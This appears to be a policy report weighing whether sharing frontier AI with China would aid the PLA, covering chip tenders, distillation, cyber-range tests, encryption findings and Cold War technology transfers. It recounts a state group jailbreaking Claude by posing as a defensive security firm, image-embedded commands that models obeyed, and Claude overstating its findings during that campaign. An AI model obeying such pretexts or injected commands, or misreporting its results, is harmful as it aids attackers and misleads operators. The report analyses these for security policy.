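McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of tenders for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell these chips to China. That July, another tender was for a server with Nvidia's H20 chips for simulation. A year earlier, a PLA unit had requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equivalent to running 10,000 processor cores for about six weeks, from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

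The Taipei Times reported that over two years, academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with a history of defense research filed 35 patent applications mentioning Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 mentioning Huawei's competing Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the Nvidia chips had arrived before the export ban.

So PLA researchers want Nvidia's chips and use them when they can. It is unclear whether the PLA depends on them, because many tenders required domestic technology and McFaul and Bresnick could not estimate how many American chips the PLA has. An Nvidia spokesman said that recycling small quantities of old products "doesn't enable anything new". Sixteen chips is a small quantity, and far too few to train a frontier model. But it is more than enough to run and fine-tune the two models the laboratory named, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B,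 since the larger would fit on two H100s.

DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from R1. If that is the model the laboratory meant, American weights reached a PLA project through a Chinese company that had improved them and put its own name on them. Anyone who shares weights with a rival's civilian firms should expect that the weights could reach the rival's military the same way.

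Ordinary customer support may also have helped. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that documents from Nvidia show it gave DeepSeek extensive technical support, which enabled DeepSeek to reach frontier capabilities. This is a politician's reading of company records, and it gives Nvidia much of the credit. But this is one of the few documented cases in which training know-how may have passed from an American company, through a commercial lab, to systems that the PLA uses.

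### Local models trained on American answers

A rival with only hosted access to a model can still transfer some of the model's ability to a closed network. The best evidence is a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in July in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, analyzed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters added two dozen military-linked cases, according to *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (Aaj TV, 2026).

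In the clearest case, researchers in PLA Unit 96941 wanted software that could summarize military source code. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could do this, but the researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had GPT-3.5 summarize code that was presumably not sensitive, then trained a domestic model on those summaries. The domestic model could run entirely within Chinese military networks, so OpenAI would never see the code it processed there.

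*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung 2026) quotes the researchers' finding of "no significant differences" between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. The researchers measured this, but the result is weak evidence unless the test was large. If each model wrote 50 summaries, and 45 of GPT-3.5's were accurate against 40 of the local model's, a standard statistical test would not count the difference as significant, even though an army relying on the local model would get twice as many inaccurate summaries.

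The two accounts disagree about who did the work. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, because the PLA gives that force unit numbers beginning with 96. The distinction matters somewhat because missile software would be more alarming than office software, but neither account establishes what code the local model later processed.

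This was a small project that used an old, cheap model, and the paper has six authors, as ChatBIT's does. It is a partial exception to the rule that a rival needs a model's weights to use it on a closed network. If the job is narrow and the rival can describe it with harmless examples, it can use answers from a hosted model instead. Even a provider that monitored every request would see only a customer asking for summaries of ordinary code.

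Other cases involve American models but are less directly related to combat. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that classifies social media posts for monitoring and moderation. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China. A team from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weak ones by hand. The team reported that this greatly improved its own model.

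In the two cases closest to weapons, Reuters did not identify an American model as the teacher. In 2024, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could carry it. The drone could then analyze live video and support navigation and targeting with its communications cut. In a 2026 paper, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines. Both teams used distillation to make a model smaller, and the larger model could just as well have been Chinese. A count of papers that mention distillation therefore overstates how much the PLA has taken from American companies.

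Distilled models are narrow, which matters to a military buyer. A model distilled on code summaries, for example, gets no better at interpreting radar images. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, told Reuters that distillation does not make its users independent of frontier AI. A distilled model also stops improving when its training ends, while developers keep releasing better successors to the original.

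Cheung argues that the papers show the minimum the PLA can do, because one to two years pass between an experiment and its publication. He is right about the delay, and secret work may well be better. But authors have reasons to publish their successes and leave out their failures, so a published result can overstate how well the same system would work in a military unit. Cheung considers the role of distilling Western models in China's AI "not decisive", but problematic.

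The PLA has also noticed that its own models are vulnerable to this kind of copying. In January 2026, researchers at its Army Engineering University published defenses against reconstructing a model's abilities from its public answers. Their concern suggests they think Chinese models have something worth copying.

### What American forces report

American forces have used commercial AI in real operations, so their record should be better evidence of its effects than Chinese tenders are. The best-known figure concerns the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven and combines satellite images, sensor reports and maps to help staff identify targets and pass them on. Probasco's earlier CSET study, *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the output of the targeting operation in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with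 about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

The comparison behind the hundredfold saving is loose because it sets a unit's exercises against a war fought two decades earlier with slower networks and older sensors. Some of the saving must come from putting everything on one screen, which takes good software but not a frontier model. To isolate AI's contribution, the Army would have to give two similar staffs the same task and let only one use AI.

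The time involved is better established. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and the corps began working with the system in 2020, so the result took years of exercises in which soldiers tried the software and engineers changed it. Much of that experience stays with the people who took part, so a rival would not gain it by receiving the same models.

Language models entered operations later. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI tools were cutting tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans still decided what to strike. By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were publicly disputing the limits on such use. These reports are good evidence that a commercial model can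 reach a battlefield, but poor evidence of how much it helps, because neither included error rates or a comparison with staff working without the tools.

Organizational problems also slow American adoption of AI. In *Coalition Operations* (2026), a CSET study of how allied forces use AI to support decisions, Probasco, Mayo and Kahn found that the main obstacles were political or bureaucratic. Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, another CSET study from the same period, argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit unless a country knows how it will turn AI into an advantage. A staff of 20 that can approve 1,000 targets in a day gains little from approving 2,000 if its aircraft can strike only 300.

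### What a model cannot supply

A weapon needs sensors to find the target, data on what the target looks like, test sites, and factories, and a model's weights contain none of these.

Suppose that a navy tracks an enemy ship by satellite, a satellite passes every 60 minutes, and analysts take 20 minutes to read each image. At a random moment the latest image is on average 30 minutes past its most recent chance of replacement, plus the 20 minutes of reading, so the ship's last known position is 50 minutes old. At 30 knots the ship could be anywhere within 25 nautical miles of it. A model that cuts the reading time to 1 minute helps, and so does a second set of satellites:

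| Satellite pass | Time to read an image | Average age of position | Distance the ship could have moved | Area to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 25 nautical miles | 1,963 square nautical miles |
| Every 60 minutes | 1 minute | 31 minutes | 15.5 nautical miles | 755 square nautical miles |
| Every 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 35 minutes | 17.5 nautical miles | 962 square nautical miles |
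| Every 30 minutes | 1 minute | 16 minutes | 8 nautical miles | 201 square nautical miles |

A rival that already has good sensors gets more from a shared model than one that doesn't. In an example with invented numbers, a model that makes reading satellite images 20 times as fast cuts the search area by about 62 percent with few satellites and by 79 percent with twice as many. The pattern is general, and China has been investing heavily in sensing.

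Data is harder to collect under water. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for AI to detect submarines, but much of the related work was measuring background noise, salinity and temperature, and mapping the seabed, all of which requires instruments in the ocean. Recordings of American submarines are scarcer still, and the public internet has none to train a model on. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s to study radar and infrared signatures faces a similar difficulty. Its researchers can use the chips to fill gaps between measurements, but they need real measurements to check the results.

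Testing matters because a system that scores well in a paper can still be useless as a weapon. For example, a drone might fly over 1,000 trucks and 10 missile launchers, recognize 90 percent of the launchers, and mistake only 5 percent of the trucks for launchers. It would raise 59 alarms, and 50 of them would be false. The enemy will also try to cause errors. In one experiment that Cheung describes, researchers at a Chinese university with military ties hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed them. Only trials against people who are trying to fool the system will show how often it fails, and those trials require ranges, vehicles and time.

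AI help with weapons design can produce a military advantage faster than any of these uses, since designers work largely on computers. Cheung and Lau report that a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. He gave no figures for time or money saved. If a fighter took two years to design, three to build as a prototype and five to test and correct, a model that halved the design time would bring it into service in nine years instead of ten. The model might save more time if it also prevented mistakes that would otherwise be found in testing, but the aircraft would still need a factory that can make its engine.

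Public sources describe more weapon designs than fielded weapons. In February 2025 Norinco, a state arms maker, unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometers an hour. The unveiling does not show that an army has fielded the vehicle, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products it reviewed had been built. In late 2024 the PLA sought robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone had supplied them.

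The physical obstacles are smallest for cheap drones, which carry ordinary cameras and are already mass-produced. Two dozen of the tenders and patents in the 2025 Reuters review involved efforts to make drones recognize targets, track them or fly in formation with little human help. China's drone industry is very large, so a better model for these tasks could spread through the country's forces quickly. But such a model has to be small enough to run on a drone, and Chinese laboratories already make their own small vision models. A shared frontier model would probably help more by writing the drones' software and generating training data than by running on the drones themselves.

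## Evidence on cyber operations

Of all the military uses of AI, cyber operations come closest to needing only the model. Some software flaws let an outsider read or change things they shouldn't. A bank's security team and a foreign spy service look for these flaws in much the same way, and would ask a model nearly the same questions. Their work differs only afterwards, when the bank fixes the flaw and the spy service keeps it secret and uses it. The model's output is code or a written description, so the spy service can copy it for free and use it without waiting for a factory to build anything.

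Defensive and offensive uses are therefore hardest to tell apart at the stage where the model helps most. A provider of hosted access sees a customer examining a program and can't tell from the request whether the work is for defense or espionage. It learns more if the customer later points the model at somebody else's network, though customers can lie about whose network it is. OpenAI has responded by screening customers as well as requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities at first. A government sharing a model with a rival would have trouble copying this approach, because the rival is the customer it trusts least.

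### Tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced that April, was the first model to finish it. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos did better and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower.

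Those networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside them. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the December results.

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Unsolved, 16 of 32 steps on average |
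| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsolved |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs |

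The gap between the two versions of Mythos, 3 against 6, could be due to chance. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear more than a third of the time. The result for GPT-6.2 Astra is much harder to attribute to luck. A model that solved Zero Energy less than 78 percent of the time would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in 12 straight runs.

The fastest of those runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. We therefore can't tell from the test whether a real defender would have noticed the intrusion in the first hour.

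AISI also ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would get less help than these results suggest. But a rival that received the weights could remove the safeguards. The results are therefore a better guide to what a state would gain from the weights than from hosted access.

A cyber range measures what a model does alone, but a military unit would use the model alongside people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial, commissioned by AISI, that randomly gave AI tools to half of its 157 participants. The trial was designed to study lower-skilled attackers, so even a large effect would be a poor guide to how much AI would help a state's specialists. They probably gain less on any single task, but they know which tasks are worth doing.

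### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented state operation of this kind used an American model through ordinary hosted access. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organizations worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. The lie was plausible because real security firms ask for the same work.

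Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, and people stepped in mainly at a few decision points. The group got into a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found, claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results before relying on them.

Checking the model's work for false claims reduces the value of the automation. If an operation would take 100 hours of skilled human work and the model does 85 of them, a team of the same size can run more than six times as many operations. If people must also spend 10 hours finding the model's false claims, each operation takes 25 hours of their time instead of 15, and the team can run four times as many. That is still a large gain for a spy service short of experts. But the share of work automated doesn't measure how important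 that work was, and people still chose whom to attack.

The campaign supports both sides of the argument about hosted access. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts, but by then the group had broken into some of its targets. The threat of being cut off also does little to deter a group that has lied about who it is, because it loses only an account and can try to open another.

### Chinese models and the PLA's cyber range

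The PLA is also interested in using Chinese models for this work. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province advertised for a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models, according to McFaul and Bresnick. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only about two months earlier. The unit wanted functions it called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Cyber ranges are for practice, so the notice is not evidence that anyone has used DeepSeek against a real target.

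How much an American model would add depends on how far behind the Chinese ones are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed American models. The Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from February 2026 on short tasks, but on the longer cyber ranges it only matched one from November 2025. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them.

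The Chinese models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Claude run, which may be better value against a network with weak defenses.

Slow fielding reduces what a rival can gain from a shared model if most of the fielding work can go ahead without the model. Cyber operations involve much less fielding work, so sharing a current American model would bring China's capability forward by close to the full gap, perhaps 4 to 7 months. The gap may have widened since, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 were large jumps. AISI doesn't treat its estimate as a prediction of how soon open models will match those two models.

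### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 AI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption, which are more valuable than flaws in individual programs. Encryption protects data with mathematics that is easy to undo with the right key and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to undo without it. Programmers can repair a faulty program in a day, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every system that relies on it, and users have to move to a different method.

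Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers found this attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

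Different discoveries alarmed the American government. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in encryption methods that the internet relies on. The flaws "have always existed". They don't affect the American post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

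Accounts conflict about the government's role. On December 3 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every lab had complied. The joint statement didn't mention a pause. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that on December 8 the NSA pushed back on the earlier reports and said it wasn't slowing AI. Officials probably asked for something, since two news organizations reported much the same request, but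 the exact terms are uncertain.

VandeHei adds that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. As with some training know-how, the essential idea may fit in a short paper, and a state that has read the paper no longer needs the model that found the idea. A rival with hosted access to a model this capable might make such a discovery by asking questions that looked like ordinary mathematics, and the provider would have to recognize the danger before sending the answer.

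Even so, the labs haven't cracked encryption, according to VandeHei, though they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. China has much less high-end computing than the United States, so a weakness that takes that much computing to exploit might be worth less to Beijing, at least until someone improves the method. The companies argue that they should continue because other countries' researchers can look for the same weaknesses. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

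A code-breaking discovery can also be used on old messages. The NSA warned on December 2 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Suppose a file that must stay secret for 10 years is sent in June 2027, the day before its owner changes to a safer encryption method. Anyone who copied the file can still benefit from breaking the old method until June 2037, because the change protects only files sent afterward. The giver could therefore lose secrets it had sent before it shared anything, whereas in most of the earlier examples it lost by arming a rival for future disputes.

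### What an operation still needs

A military cyber operation begins with getting into the target's network, a step that AISI's earlier ranges skipped by starting inside it. Models can help with this step because many organizations leave simple openings. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. But a network that controls missiles may have no connection to the internet, in which case an attacker needs an agent, a supplier or a technician who can carry something inside.

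Harder targets still stop some models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. Its average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100 percent, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection was 52 percent, barely up from 51. Evading detection matters less to a thief who needs only a few minutes of access than to a spy who wants to stay for years. These limits may not last long, given how quickly Zero Energy went from unsolved to solved.

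Frontier AI is easier to convert into an advantage in espionage than in sabotage, because sabotage requires the attacker to understand much more about the system it has broken into. An attacker stealing documents can copy everything and sort it later, a job language models do well. An attacker who wants to shut down a port's cranes for a day must know which computer controls them, what happens if it stops, and how soon the staff can go back to manual control. A model can read some of this in manuals, but the rest depends on how that port is wired, and the attacker may have to buy the same equipment and practice on it.

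A long campaign also needs infrastructure, including computers in other countries to hide the attack's origin and storage for stolen data. A state that already runs cyber operations has these, so a shared model would help China's existing units more than it would help a country starting from nothing. The same was true of satellites, where the state with good sensors gained most.

Timing is perhaps the largest obstacle to using cyber operations in battle. Hackers have to break in before military forces need their help, but breaking in too early risks discovery. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which required its hackers to be ready for a date that generals chose.

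Automation can offset some of this uncertainty by helping an attacker maintain more footholds. In a hypothetical case where each hidden foothold in an enemy network has a 90 percent chance of surviving each month, a single foothold has a 28 percent chance of still being there if the order comes after a year. With five footholds, the chance that at least one is left is 81 percent. A unit that could previously maintain only one foothold might maintain five if a model did most of the work. But the calculation assumes that defenders find each foothold separately, and a single thorough inspection could remove all five.

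### Which side the models help more

Defenders can use the same models, and so far have done so on a very large scale. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. In two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones.

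Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The weaknesses involved weren't new. The two statements can be reconciled if attackers are using AI for attacks they would previously have done by hand. Open models already in circulation are part of the problem, and refusing to share a frontier model wouldn't remove them.

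Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more for now because they can use AI more freely. An attacker can let an agent try something without worrying about whether it breaks the target's computer. A hospital that let an agent change its systems overnight might disable its pharmacy, so someone has to approve each fix, schedule it and take responsibility for it. This gives attackers an advantage of months, and perhaps much longer against organizations that are slow to approve changes. Hospitals could reduce that advantage by accepting more risk from their own agents once attackers' agents posed a larger one.

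For a government considering whether to share a model, the important question is how much its own defenders can fix before the rival gets it. In a hypothetical case, a flaw affects 1,000 important systems in the sharing country, and 100 of them run on equipment that nobody can update. Each month operators fix half of the remaining fixable systems, but those 100 stay vulnerable. The NSA has given reason to worry about such systems, warning that some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life.

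| Head start for the giver's defenders | Systems still exposed when the rival finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 1 month | 550 |
| 2 months | 325 |
| 4 months | 156 |
| 7 months | 107 |

Delaying sharing by four months removes 84 percent of the exposure, while three more months remove only another 5 percent. This is a good argument for sharing an older model instead of the newest one. The delay helps only if the giver's defenders use the head start, and only for flaws the older model can find.

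### When the rival's defenses improve

A rival that used a shared model only to protect its hospitals, banks and ministries would be keeping a promise of civilian use, but the country that shared the model could still lose access to those networks for spying. Spy services often get into foreign networks through flaws that the owners don't know about, and the model would help the owners find those flaws.

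How much spying the giver loses depends on how many separate ways it has into each network. If the rival finds half of the flaws the giver secretly exploits, and the giver has only one way into each network, it loses access to half the networks. If it has three ways into each, it loses a network only when the rival finds all three, which happens about one time in eight. If this spying is worth 20, the giver loses 10 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, compared with the 5 it gained from the transfer in the original illustration. A giver with only one way into each network could therefore lose more than it gains, even if the rival never attacks anyone, makes a demand or breaks a rule.

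If both countries use the same software and the rival reports the flaws it finds to the software's makers, the repairs also protect the giver, which is some compensation for the loss. If the rival quietly fixes only its own systems, the giver loses its way in and remains open to attack through the same flaws. An agreement could require reporting, and the giver could check compliance by using the same model to search the software for flaws the rival never reported. This check would be imperfect because the two countries' searches won't find identical flaws.

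The NSA has faced a similar choice with encryption. By urging everyone to adopt methods that resist the new attacks, it gave up some of its future ability to read foreign messages, since foreigners can follow public advice too. It evidently thought protecting American secrets was worth more. A government could reach the same conclusion about sharing defensive tools with a rival, particularly if its own economy has more to lose from cyberattacks. It would have to accept that its spies would lose some of their ability to collect intelligence, and they would have a strong influence on the decision.

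### Chinese concern about Mythos

Chinese officials seem to share the American view that a model like Mythos can easily be converted into military advantage. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that they feared someone could turn Mythos, which they couldn't get, into an offensive cyber weapon. At the time, China was publicly promoting cheap, open AI abroad, and Xi Jinping was soon to meet Donald Trump. China's top intelligence official has also warned about American models.

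These worries are evidence of how a state without access sees the matter, but much weaker evidence of what Mythos can do to Chinese networks. Officials who want a larger budget for domestic AI or are preparing for a negotiation have a reason to describe the American model as frightening. Still, the fear is reasonable given the public results. Anthropic's customers could find flaws in software that Chinese companies also use, and Beijing had no way to know how many of those flaws American agencies would hear about first.

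Withholding a model therefore has a drawback that Washington could easily overlook. If China expects Mythos to end up in American cyber units, it has reason to spend more on its own, and in Fearon's model military spending can leave rivals worse off even when nobody attacks. Sharing the whole model would ease China's fear by giving it the same weapon. The United States could instead use the model to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the makers, with Chinese users getting the repairs at the same time as everyone else. This would give China some protection without access to the model, though China would have to believe that the Americans hadn't kept the most useful flaws for themselves.

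## Past transfers made for civilian use only

After the Second World War, Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union, and copies of them powered Soviet-built fighters in Korea. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in a nuclear explosion. Both cases are reasons to doubt a rival's promise to use shared AI only for civilian purposes. But the Soviet Union may never have promised to limit the engines to civilian use, and more than two dozen other countries have built civilian nuclear reactors without trying to build a bomb.

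### The Nene engine

The Rolls-Royce Nene was the most powerful jet engine of its day. In the spring of 1946, Moscow ordered 20 Nenes and Derwents, a smaller Rolls-Royce engine. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the order came with a warning that refusal could worsen relations and deprive Britain of Soviet timber it badly needed. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that the Soviets might be producing copies within three to five years. The Air Ministry was less worried because Rolls-Royce was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any buyer. Attlee approved the sale. In 1951 the minister of supply, George Strauss, told Parliament that the total was 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents (Hansard, 1951).

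The public record gives little support to the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that the Soviets promised not to use the engines for military purposes. When a member of Parliament called the sale a blunder, Strauss answered only that the engines were no longer secret when Britain supplied them. The British Embassy in Washington made the same point that September, according to Papers Past's *Attack On Britain By U.S. Senator*. If Moscow had broken a promise, Strauss and the embassy would both have had good reason to mention it. The Nene is therefore poor evidence about whether rivals keep their word, and much better evidence about how fast a capable rival can copy a finished product.

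The Soviet government ordered Vladimir Klimov's design bureau to copy the Nene for mass production. According to *Hold on to your shovel, it’s time to clear the snow!*, from Canada's national science museums (Ingenium), the copy was called the RD-45, and an improved version, the VK-1, soon followed. Smithsonian magazine reports that copies were in the first MiG-15 fighters 18 months after the first shipment, half the shortest time Bevin had feared. By 1950 the Soviets had hundreds of MiG-15s and were building more than 200 a month.

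The copying was harder than that timetable suggests. Soviet engineers measured the Derwent's parts and analyzed its metals fairly quickly, but they struggled to replace a nickel alloy that kept its shape under prolonged heat. Their substitute was strong enough at high temperatures but slowly stretched, and uneven combustion cracked the combustion chambers of early copies. According to an appendix to a National Academies report, the critical technology of commercial jet engines likewise lay in design, materials and manufacturing, not in the finished engine. Soviet industry in the 1940s could close the gap between having an engine and being able to make it, but Gilli and Gilli's account of the J-20 suggests that this gap has since become much wider.

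Rolls-Royce kept designing better engines, but this did not protect anyone in Korea. The Soviet Union converted the technology to military use faster than Britain did. Britain put relatively few Nenes into its own aircraft, while the Soviet Union eventually built more than 13,000 MiG-15s. The Soviet Union also passed the technology on to China, which built the VK-1 under license.

Britain's allies suffered much of the harm from its sale of jet engines to the Soviet Union. The MiG-15 outclassed every American fighter in Korea except the F-86. Hansard's *Jet Aero-Engines (Russia)* records that Britain did not consult the Dominions, the self-governing Commonwealth countries, before the sale. Australia was a Dominion, and its pilots later faced MiG-15s over Korea. A supplier that considers only its own gains and losses can approve a transfer that leaves its alliance worse off overall.

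Without the Nene sale, the Soviet Union would probably still have built a first-rate jet fighter, but later. The MiG-15 entered service in 1949. By 1953 the Soviets had finished testing a fighter engine that was not directly based on British or German designs, and in May 1954 they displayed large bombers with powerful engines of their own. Judging by these dates, the Nene saved them about four years. The true figure could be higher, because Soviet engineers learned from the Nene, or lower, because copying it took time they could have spent on their own designs.

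But the Korean War fell within those four years. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the MiG-15 would have had no realistic chance of controlling the air over Korea without a British engine. Even with one, it didn't gain control, and American pilots shot down more aircraft than they lost, perhaps because they had better training and a stronger command.

Britain was more careful in the early 1950s, when it wanted to export the Comet airliner with a newer engine, the Avon. According to *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (Engel, 2000), Soviet bomber fleets lacked exactly this type of engine. A secret British paper reproduced by History Commons warned that releasing civil versions of military engines to airlines without controls would also be a security risk.

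The cabinet therefore attached conditions to the sales. No Comet could fly over Communist territory. British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance on British soil for the first 18 months, and any spare engine kept in a foreign country had to stay in a building that the British owned and supervised. These rules controlled who had access to the engines, so they relied much less on the buyer's word. American officials still objected that airlines cared more about profit than precautions. The rules were never really tested, because several Comets broke up in flight, Britain grounded the rest in 1954, and the Soviets built similar engines without the Comets.

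### CIRUS and India's 1974 test

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) describes the agency's two jobs as giving members technical help and running safeguards, which are checks that nobody is misusing civil nuclear plants or diverting their material.

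Canada agreed to supply India with a reactor, later called CIRUS, before the IAEA existed. The United States sold India the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. In the 1956 agreement with Canada, India promised that the reactor and any products resulting from its use would be "employed for peaceful purposes only". The American contract limited the heavy water to research into, and use of, atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Neither document defined "peaceful", and the reactor was never under IAEA safeguards.

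The 40-megawatt CIRUS reactor started up in July 1960. A reactor of this kind makes roughly 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day, so 250 days at full power would yield about 10 kilograms, more than enough for one bomb. The plutonium is mixed into the used fuel, and India built its own plant to extract it in the mid-1960s.

India's suppliers warned it against using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive. The United States told India in 1970 that it would regard such use as a breach of the contract, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, sent a similar warning in 1971. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement for a hypothetical case. On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, with a yield of about 8 to 10 kilotons, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

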